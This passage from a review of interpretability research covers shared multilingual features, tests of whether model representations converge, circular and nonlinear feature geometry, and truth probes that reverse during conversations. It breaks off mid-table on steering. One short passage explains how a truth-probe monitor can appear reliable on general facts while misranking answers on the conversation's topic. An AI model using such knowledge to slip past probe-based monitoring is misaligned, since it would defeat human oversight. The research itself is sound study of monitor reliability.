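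h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

The vector b is a constant. Each v is a fixed direction of length 1, which researchers call a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. Training keeps most of the f values at zero, so only a few features describe any one activation. Training uses no labels, so researchers work out afterward what each feature responds to. A feature that is active for plurals in English, German and Turkish is a direction that the three languages share.

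In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a linear probe and found the 32 features that influenced it most.

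These sets overlapped by up to 50% for the same concept in different languages, measured as the features in both sets divided by the features in either. At 50%, two sets of 32 share about 21 features. By comparison, the multilingual features for different grammatical properties, such as past tense and plural number, overlapped by 13.9% on average. The overlap between languages was similar in the two models, so sharing doesn't seem to require a balanced mix of languages.

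Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every feature that was among the top 32 in at least two languages. The average accuracy of the Llama 3 probes fell to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a small group of widely shared features accounts for most of what the probes detect.

To test whether the model uses its features for tense, number and gender, researchers changed one feature at a time while the model was translating. This often changed the intended property in the output and rarely affected the others, but the researchers had to set the features to unusually high values, and the model sometimes produced nonsense.

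The method may overstate how much languages share concepts, because the autoencoders were trained on mostly English text. They were unlikely to learn a direction that matters only in Turkish, for example, although Brinkmann and colleagues checked that they could reconstruct activations from other languages.

### Model size

The best-known evidence that sharing increases with scale comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. The study used a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features reproduce the computations of a model's layers instead of its activations.

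They took paragraphs on many topics in English, French and Chinese and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For every paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they then computed

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version.

The baseline was the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Overlap between translations was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that don't share an alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

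This is better evidence of growing abstraction than a rising probe score, because extra dimensions alone would not lead a model to reuse the same feature in French and Chinese. But the comparison covers only two models and does not give their sizes. The smaller one may have learned less Chinese, which would explain why the gap was largest for Chinese. The result also depends on the two feature dictionaries, since a larger dictionary can split one broad feature into several narrow ones.

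Model families can also differ greatly. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), languages shared about 90% of features in Gemma, while in two Qwen models the shared proportion rose with depth in almost the same way.

An older study, *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (Del and Fishel, 2022), covers more model sizes and shows no clear trend. It compared four XLM-R models with 270 million to 10.7 billion parameters and five XGLM models, which predict the next token, with 564 million to 7.5 billion. For each entry of the activation vector, the study correlated the values for English sentences with those for their translations, then averaged the absolute correlations over all entries. This score isn't affected by a constant shift between languages, so it would be 1 if m were zero.

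In every model, similarity was highest in the middle layers and fell toward the final layers. Del and Fishel present this pattern as common to all model sizes and do not claim that similarity increases with size.

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) report in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* that larger models move away from a shared representation. They gave models multiple-choice questions in many languages and used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, to see which words those activations were closest to. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, English versions of the answers were more probable than versions in the language of the question. In Gemma 2 27B, versions in the language of the question were more probable from layer 22 onward.

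This need not conflict with Anthropic's result, because a longer z(ℓ) moves an activation closer to Chinese words but leaves concept directions just as parallel. A second finding is harder to reconcile with growing abstraction. The larger models in the study were more accurate but gained little in consistency, which measures how similarly a model ranks the answers to the same question in different languages. A shared representation of the question should make the rankings more alike, unless the later layers process it differently in each language.

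### Training data

The amount of training text in each language could matter more than the number of parameters. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, using small models each trained on one language. They compared the models with CKA, a score that is high when sentences with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other, even if the two models' activations point in unrelated directions. Between models trained on 1,000 megabytes of text each, the average score was 0.78 for sentences paired with their translations and 0.17 for randomly paired sentences.

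The scores rose with each increase in data, from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. The models for 5 and 10 megabytes have 39 million parameters and the others have 125 million, so the rise between 10 and 100 megabytes could be due to data, model size or both. The other two increases can't be due to model size.

There is no equally well-controlled test of parameter count. Five monolingual models with about a billion parameters, built by different groups, scored 0.71 on average, slightly below the 125-million-parameter models. But they also differed in language, design and training data, so this doesn't show that size has no effect.

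CKA scores can also be misleading. Del and Fishel found scores near zero in the later layers of a modified XLM-R model, even though it transferred from English to French about as well as the standard version. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for a more concrete link by finding a rotation that maps the English model's activations onto the German model's. They used it to insert the English model's activation for one country into the German model as it processed a sentence about another. This made the inserted country's capital more probable in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the activation came from the German model itself and about 50% for random activations. Any increase counted, so the German model didn't necessarily output the new capital.

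In multilingual models, languages with little training data share concepts less with other languages. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*. They computed difference-in-means directions for seven concepts, including truthfulness, fairness and harmfulness, in up to 16 languages, and measured how parallel the directions were between each pair of languages.

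In BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, parallelism was lowest for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, each of which made up 0.5% or less of the training data. Larger models distinguished positive from negative examples more accurately within each language, but this accuracy measures how well a concept can be decoded in one language, not whether languages share a representation of it.

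The languages themselves are probably not the obstacle. Zhou and colleagues found that a Swahili model trained on 1,000 megabytes had a middle-layer similarity of 0.82 with the English model, about as high as for better-resourced languages.

*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on resources in an attempt to improve logical reasoning. Models often call an argument valid because its conclusion is plausible. To counter this, the researchers trained small networks to turn the activations for an ordinary argument into those for the same argument with letters in place of words. They trained the networks only on English, then tested the intervention in ten languages. The score in the table is accuracy, with a penalty if it depends on how plausible the conclusion is, averaged over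 six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Test languages | Without intervention | With intervention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1 | 97.0 | 38.9 |
| Six high-resource languages | 47.8 | 85.6 | 37.8 |
| Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | 52.0 | 68.4 | 16.4 |

The gain was nearly as large in the high-resource languages as in English, but less than half as large in the low-resource ones. The models may represent logical form differently in the low-resource languages, or they may interpret the arguments less accurately. The transfer also doesn't show that the languages share a single direction, because the networks are nonlinear.

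### Abstraction or translation into English

Languages could also share directions because the model translates everything into English internally. Parallelism would be high then too, so high parallelism doesn't show that the shared representation is independent of any particular language. A model that relied on English this way would lose distinctions that English doesn't make.

Some results suggest that English has a special role. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) blended activations for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and Dutch. The models' accuracy generally stayed between their accuracies in the two languages, which suggests that the fact and the language are separable. However, the models tended to answer in English. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that shared features for "large" often had stronger direct effects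 on English words than on French or Chinese ones.

They nevertheless concluded that Haiku's features are genuinely multilingual, with English as the default output. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had classed as multilingual were active in all three languages, but only 10 of the 27 were influential enough to appear in their simplified diagrams for all three prompts. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model output a synonym in the language of the question.

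Other evidence is hard to explain by translation into English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixes of languages and found shared representations even without English or any dominant language. The monolingual models of Zhou and colleagues had almost no English to translate into. Brinkmann and colleagues found a feature that was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. English marks gender mainly on pronouns, so a translation would lose much of this information.

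Xu and colleagues' measurements in LLaMA-2-7B-chat also don't fit the idea that the model translates other languages into English. The directions for the other languages were more similar to each other than to the English direction, whereas translation should have brought them all close to English. However, the data for the other languages was machine-translated, which may have introduced some of the similarity.

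Some features remain specific to a language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified 540 among two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle and late layers. This count depends on how strictly "specific" is defined, and many features fall between language-specific and fully shared. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the features most associated with toxic text overlapped more between some languages than others, depending partly on how closely related the languages were. Features found in English still helped detect toxic text in other languages.

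## Whether larger models converge on the same representations

If capable models all organize concepts similarly, finding a truth direction in one is evidence that others have one too. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this similarity for some concepts. Researchers have tested a related hypothesis, about representations as a whole, on many models.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

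Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data or different kinds of input. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and texts are two sets of shadows of the same world. They suggest three causes. Fewer representations suit a model that has to do many tasks, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend toward simple solutions.

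Activations from two models can't be compared entry by entry, because the widths may differ and matching entries don't represent the same thing. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each model represents as similar. For each input, they found the ten nearest neighbors in each model's activation space and scored the models by the fraction of neighbors they shared. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language model the captions. The score is high if images that are close together in the vision model's space have captions that are close together in the language model's.

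Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of vision models. The similarity scores between language and vision models reached only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match and chance is about 0.01 (10/1,023). Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong or weak alignment.

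### How width and depth inflate similarity scores

Other measures use the similarities between all pairs of inputs, not only between neighbors. CKA, the score used earlier to compare models trained on different languages, is one of them. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such measures can be high even for unrelated representations.

Suppose two models process n inputs, and their activations have d₁ and d₂ entries. CKA starts from the covariance between each entry in one model and each entry in the other. If the activations are unrelated, the true covariances are all zero, but estimates from a finite sample are slightly off. When all entries are independent and have a variance of 1, the expected square of each estimate is 1/(n − 1). There are d₁d₂ of them, so their squares add up to an expected total, the null cross-covariance energy,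 of

d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

CKA divides this total by the corresponding quantity within each model, which also grows with width. For two models of the same width d, the chance level is about d/(n + d), or roughly d/n when d is much smaller than n. The table shows the chance level for 1,000 inputs.

| Width of both models | Null cross-covariance energy | Chance level of CKA | Chance level of shared neighbors |
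|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,000 | 64,064 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Making both models eight times as wide multiplies the energy by 64. Two wide models can therefore have a CKA of 0.89 even if their representations have nothing in common. The chance level for shared neighbors doesn't depend on width, because it is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbors and n is the number of inputs.

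The example exaggerates the problem for real models, whose activations vary appreciably in far fewer directions than their width allows. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula that uses effective dimensionality instead of width. If the effective dimensionality is 100 in both models, the chance level of CKA with 1,000 inputs is 0.10, however wide the models are.

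Depth is a second source of inflation. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while a model with 80 layers and one with 40 have 3,200. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average in the first case and 3.6 in the second. The real inflation is smaller because neighboring layers resemble each other, but it still grows with the number of pairs.

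### Calibration by shuffling

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with a random one. They use the same shuffled order for every layer, compare all pairs of layers again and record the highest score. Repeating this many times shows how high the score gets by chance, given the models' dimensions and depths. If τ is the threshold that only 5% of these scores exceed, the calibrated score is

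(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below τ. Suppose a narrow model scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.50, and a wide one scores 0.92 with a threshold of 0.89. Their calibrated scores are 0.40 and 0.27, so the wide model now has the lower score.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 captioned images as the original study. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability.

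| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (mismatch after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbors | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in the global measures largely disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbors remained. The main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis therefore still holds, since Huh and colleagues had relied on neighbors and reported only a very weak trend in CKA. But that evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because Gröger and colleagues also found that models place the same inputs close together but differ in how close they place them. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on shared local neighborhoods. This is a weaker claim, because models with identical distances must have the same neighbors, but the reverse is not true.

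### Structure or distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that this comparison mixes two distinctions. The neighbor score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two distinctions, the paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances: the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs.

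After calibration, all 204 model pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You and colleagues then counted each shared neighbor or link less if the two models disagreed about its length. If the lengths are a and b, after rescaling each model's distances, the weight is

exp(−|log(a/b)| / t),

where a smaller t is stricter. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained.

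| t | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Agreement left, neighbors | Agreement left, tree links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You et al. conclude that models converge much more on local and global structure than on metric geometry. The drop to under 6% is so large mainly because the last requirement is so strict. Lengths that differed by about 17% on average, with many differing by less, would produce roughly the same percentages. The increase with model size also weakened as the requirement became stricter, which is more informative than the drop itself.

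The evidence for global structure is weaker than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found in October that these nearest-neighbor links make up about 88% of the links the models share. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as the neighbor score, which explains why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between the two. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

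They also questioned whether calibration had shown that global convergence disappears. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and the layers where it is greatest set the threshold for the highest score. A real match between two layers with a chance level of 0.1 might then have to exceed a threshold of 0.5 set by other layers. The table shows the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size in four families.

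| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues calibrated scores at a fixed layer instead, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Two of the families have only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. Even the trend in shared neighbors depends on whether extreme activation values are capped before comparing the models. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, it went from 0.84 to −0.92 without the cap.

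### Coarse and fine agreement

Ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs are also not very local, since they make up about 1% of the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million images in *Back into Plato's Cave*, which made the ten nearest neighbors much more similar to the original. For a picture of a car, a vision model might find cars in the same pose, while a language model might find captions that name the same make. Agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbors, but it stayed stable when the number of neighbors grew with the collection. The two models therefore seem to share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

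The similarity between the representations of language and vision models may also be leveling off as language models become more capable. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones were less similar to vision models than the earlier trend would predict from their scores on reasoning benchmarks. The trend partly continued when capability was measured on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction. The original authors do not seem to have published a reply to these criticisms, although Koepke and colleagues thank one of them, Phillip Isola, for discussing their disagreements openly.

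Language models' representations agree much more with each other than with those of vision models, and agreement between language models matters more for probing. In the larger collections, agreement between models of the same kind stayed at 0.35–0.62. One such pair, OpenLLaMA 3B and 13B, comes from a single family, so its agreement doesn't show how similar independently developed models are. But Koepke and colleagues also compared six language models from different families on captions for images of the same type of object, and the rank correlations between the models' distances were 0.94–0.98.

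Language models can have similar representations without having learned the same concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.864 before training and 0.612 after it. Untrained networks can have similar representations because they have similar architectures and process the same words. Shuffling can't correct for this because it also breaks the link between the two models' activations for the same text. The paper concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared architecture and data statistics, not from convergence on a common model of reality. The two scores don't establish this, because trained models could be similar for different reasons than untrained ones.

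Scale may not be the main cause of convergence either, since a model's training task can matter more than its size. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) reports on a text model with 109 million parameters that learned from pairs of observations of the same scene. Its representations were closer to those of the tested vision models than the representations of language models with up to 72 billion parameters were.

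### From shared neighbors to shared directions

Two models can give every statement the same nearest neighbors and still differ completely in how abstractly they represent truth. Suppose both models represent true and false statements about cities and numbers as four tight clusters of 100 statements each, one for each class. The ten nearest neighbors of any statement are then in its own class. These neighbors can match perfectly even if one model arranges the clusters in the square described earlier and the other in the tetrahedron, but only in the square does the direction that separates true from false statements about cities also work for numbers. The spanning tree hardly helps distinguish the two arrangements, because only three of its 399 links connect different clusters.

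If two models had the same distances between all inputs, the activations of one would be a rotated, shifted or mirrored copy of the other's. These operations preserve the angles between directions, so parallelism would be the same in both models. The Platonic hypothesis, taken literally, therefore implies that researchers could infer from one model how abstract a concept is in another, but the Aristotelian hypothesis doesn't. Even with identical geometry, both models could have the tetrahedron and so lack a single truth direction.

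Copying a direction unchanged from one model to the other wouldn't work either. If truth lies along (1, 0) in one model and the other model's representation is rotated by 90 degrees, the copied direction is perpendicular to the second model's truth direction. Models of different widths also have activation vectors with different numbers of entries. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fit a linear map from each model's activations to the other's, using neutral text without concept labels. If the matrix M maps activations from model A to model B and N maps them back, a steering vector v from model A becomes Mv in model B. A probe w transforms differently under a change of coordinates and becomes Nᵀw.

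With such a map, some directions transfer between models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved a probe from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one, where it was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used the same approach to steer large models with vectors found in small ones. These methods need access to both models' activations, so they can't predict where a direction will be in a model that hasn't been trained yet.

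The map between two models' representations can be simple. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, took one model's activation for "France", rotated and rescaled it, and inserted it into another model in place of "Germany" in "The capital of Germany is". They counted a success if the second model then answered "Paris". Across 20 pairs of models from eight families, the median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when the replacement came from the second model itself and at most 2.2% for random or shuffled rotations. Because a rotation preserves angles, this is better evidence of shared geometry between language models than neighbor scores are. But the experiment concerns the activations that models use to look up facts, and doesn't test whether concepts such as truth have matching directions.

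Larger models also showed no sign of being more interchangeable. Activations from Gemma 2 27B worked in Llama 3.1 8B 35% of the time, while those from Gemma 2 9B worked 41% of the time. In Qwen 2.5 7B, activations from Qwen 2.5 14B worked 37% of the time and those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B worked 43% of the time. Each pair was tested on the facts that both models knew, so differences in the questions may partly explain these small gaps.

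## Concepts that are not one fixed direction

Comparing a concept's direction between contexts or models assumes that the concept has a single direction. Some concepts occupy a plane instead, and others seem to change direction or even reverse during a conversation. If such cases become more common as models grow, larger models could represent some concepts less linearly even while probe scores rise.

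### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude do, or parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, in calendar order, and the months of the year on another circle.

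If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day k sits near the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

A linear probe can still pick out any single day. A probe that points toward Monday gives Monday a score of 1, Tuesday and Sunday 0.62, and the other four days less than 0, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. A straight line can also separate the weekend from the other days, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbors. No straight line in this plane can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days.

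The circle has no single direction for "one day later". The step from Monday to Tuesday points 51 degrees away from the step from Tuesday to Wednesday, and the average cosine between the seven steps is −1/6. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday moves it slightly back toward Wednesday. Probes can therefore identify every day perfectly even when the steps between days have a negative average cosine. Engels and colleagues agree that the circle is linear in a weaker sense, since it lies in a plane that a linear map can find.

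They also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. They then moved the activation at the word "Monday" to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as inserting the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 prompts correctly, so having the circle isn't enough to do the task.

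The test shows that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they count around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they transplanted part of the activation from such a prompt into an ordinary addition prompt, the model often output the number 14, and never a month.

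The circle is also probably not continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday, which suggested that the space between two days represents times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), using Llama-3.1-8B and prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to a neighboring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

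This geometry doesn't seem to get weaker or stronger in larger models. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compared how well circles, lines and clusters fit the activations for dates and times, and found consistent shapes in Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The shape depended more on the question than on model size. Dates formed a circle in prompts about who did something first, but clusters in prompts about who was born in a given season. The clusters fit no better in larger models, scoring 7.0 at 3B, 6.6 at 8B and 6.0 at 70B (higher is better), although the researchers ran the two larger models with compressed weights, which may have lowered their scores.

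Theory gives a reason to expect circles in models of any size. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) note that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry produces a circle in simple word-vector models, and their predictions also match large language models. Since the symmetry is in the text, a larger model trained on similar text should learn the same circle.

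### Storing a sequence by magnitude

The days of the week are still represented by directions, though they need two. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer departure from linearity in small networks that had to memorize up to nine symbols and repeat them in order. The networks were gated recurrent units, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and store all the information they need in a single vector.

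The smallest networks stored position as magnitude. In a simplified version, the sequence a, b, c becomes

1·v(a) + 0.1·v(b) + 0.01·v(c),

where each v is a symbol's vector. The network outputs the symbol with the largest contribution, subtracts that contribution, and continues with the next largest. No linear probe can tell whether b is in second place. If the symbols' vectors are at right angles, the score along v(b) is 0.1 when b is only second, 1 when it is only first and 1.1 when it is both, so the "yes" cases lie on both sides of a "no" case. The second digit of a decimal number poses the same problem, since no threshold on the number reveals it.

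Csordás and colleagues tested each kind of coding by trying to replace one or more stored symbols and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. The table shows the success rate by width.

| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighboring symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
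| Magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Here, linear coding clearly increased with width. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which are hard to fit into 64 dimensions but easy to fit into 1,024. The magnitude edit still worked in wide networks, possibly because they also store symbols one after another, so its success there doesn't rule out linear coding.

Unlike large language models, these networks learned one artificial task and had to compress the whole sequence into one vector, whereas a transformer can use the activations of earlier tokens. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large models could still use magnitude in this way, because they have far more features than dimensions, but they didn't test it. For now, the result shows that training can produce nonlinear codes when width is limited, and that more width removed the need for them in this task.

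### Truth in the course of a conversation

Truth probes usually learn from isolated statements. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested what happens to such probes later in a conversation, mainly in the 27-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 3. They paired yes-or-no questions with both possible answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" with "Yes" and "No", and trained a probe on the activation at the answer. They then computed

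margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the other answer),

which is negative if the probe tends to rank the answers the wrong way round.

In a first experiment, the user announced "opposite day", and the conversation included two reversed answers as examples. The margin on unrelated science questions became negative. The instruction acted much like "not" in the negation problem. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained their later probes on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

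That wasn't enough to make the probes reliable. The researchers replayed one conversation in which an AI comes to describe itself as conscious, and another in which it explains the power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive on general science questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers changed in a similar way, as the table shows.

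| Questions | Correct answers without a conversation | Correct answers after it |
|---|---|---|
| General science | 99% | 95% in both |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

People can dispute which answers about AI consciousness are factual, so the chakra conversation is the better evidence. The reversal also happened when Gemma had generated its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted debate between two AIs, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. It changed much less after the model had supposedly written a science-fiction story.

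Someone using a probe as a monitor could be misled by checking the probe on general facts during the conversation. The probe would seem to still work, even though it ranks false answers above true ones on the subject under discussion.

The effect was larger in larger models. It was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 than in the 27B version, and the 4B version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues caution that the 4B model may be worse at processing context. They couldn't repeat the full experiment in Qwen3 14B, which answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation. Its representations did reverse on opposite day, however.

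A model that tracks context well will probably have representations that change more over a conversation. Representing what a speaker treats as true helps a model predict what the speaker will say next, and a capable model can infer this from fewer cues and apply it to more questions. A model that didn't use the conversation would have perfectly stable representations, but that stability wouldn't make them more abstract.

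In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the angle by which an accompanying text turns a model's truth direction for individual statements. On political claims, a relevant text turned the direction 12–14 degrees further than an irrelevant one in an 8B Llama model and 18–21 degrees further in a 12B Mistral model. In two models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, there was no significant difference. This is weak evidence for an effect of size, because the four models come from four different families, and on some legal texts the irrelevant text turned the direction further even in the two larger models.

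The clearest evidence against a simple trend comes from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had it play historical figures such as Darwin. With a suitable prompt, the model took on the character in every identity test. But false statements the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, still had truth scores close to those of other false statements. Fine-tuning the model on examples of a character's answers raised these scores by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

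The two studies may not conflict. Telling a model to play Darwin makes the pretense explicit, as a story does, and stories had little effect on Gemma either. In the conversations that reversed the margin, the AI had apparently made the claims as itself rather than in a role. The studies also used different model families and questions, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to model size.

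### A direction that moves or statements that change sides

One reply to these findings is that a concept can be linear within each context even if its direction changes between contexts. Weekdays support a mild version of this. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. The preceding text shifted all seven points by about the same amount and largely kept their arrangement. Subtracting each excerpt's average reduced the scatter within a weekday from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius. Such a shift can make a probe's threshold inaccurate, but it doesn't change the directions between days.

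A rotation is more serious because a probe trained in one context may not work at all in another. By the definition used here, a concept whose direction rotates between two contexts isn't abstract across them, though it may still be abstract across topics within each. Alternatively, the model may have no general concept, only separate cues for each topic, as may be true of some domain-specific truth directions.

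Training a new probe inside the conversation on general questions only, then testing it on the conversation's topic, is more informative than training it on the topic itself. A probe trained on the topic can succeed by using cues specific to that topic, so its success would not show which explanation is correct. The table gives the AUROC expected under each explanation.

| Explanation | Old probe on general questions | New probe on the conversation's topic |
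|---|---|---|
| The truth direction has moved | Fails or reverses | Works |
| The direction is the same, but the topic's statements have changed sides | Works | Reverses |
| No truth direction covers both kinds of question | May work | Near chance |

The first opposite-day result fits the first row, because the old probe reversed even on general questions. The consciousness and chakra conversations fit the second row better, because the old probe kept working on general questions but reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. That pattern suggests a direction that covers many topics but represents something closer to "true according to the current speaker" than "true", so it isn't a lack of abstraction. Retraining the probe on general questions wouldn't help, because it would probably yield the same direction.

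The model might still represent facts along another direction. Researchers could test this by training a probe on many conversations, always labeling statements by whether they are factually true, and testing it on conversations and topics left out of training. If the probe worked, the model would have a stable representation of truth that probes trained on isolated statements miss. Repeating the test on several sizes of one model family would show whether that representation becomes stronger with scale, as long as the conversations change the answers of both small and large models.

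## Whether steering works better in larger models

Most of the evidence so far comes from probes, which can't show whether a direction affects a model's output. Steering tests this directly. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a probe on Gemma-2-2B that was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect.

Studies disagree on whether the effect of steering falls, stays level or rises with model size, partly because they measured it differently. One might expect steering to work better in larger models if they represent concepts more abstractly.

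### Scoring the effect of a push

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, introduced a widely used score. They gave chat models multiple-choice questions in which one answer matches a behavior and the other doesn't, and computed

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer).

A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities, so m is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers. Tan and colleagues then added λs to the activations, where s is the difference in means and λ sets the strength. They tried seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the average m at each value. The slope is the behavior's steerability.

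Other studies report changes in probability, which depend on where the model starts. The table shows what happens when m changes by 1.

| Probability of the matching answer | After raising m by 1 | After lowering m by 1 |
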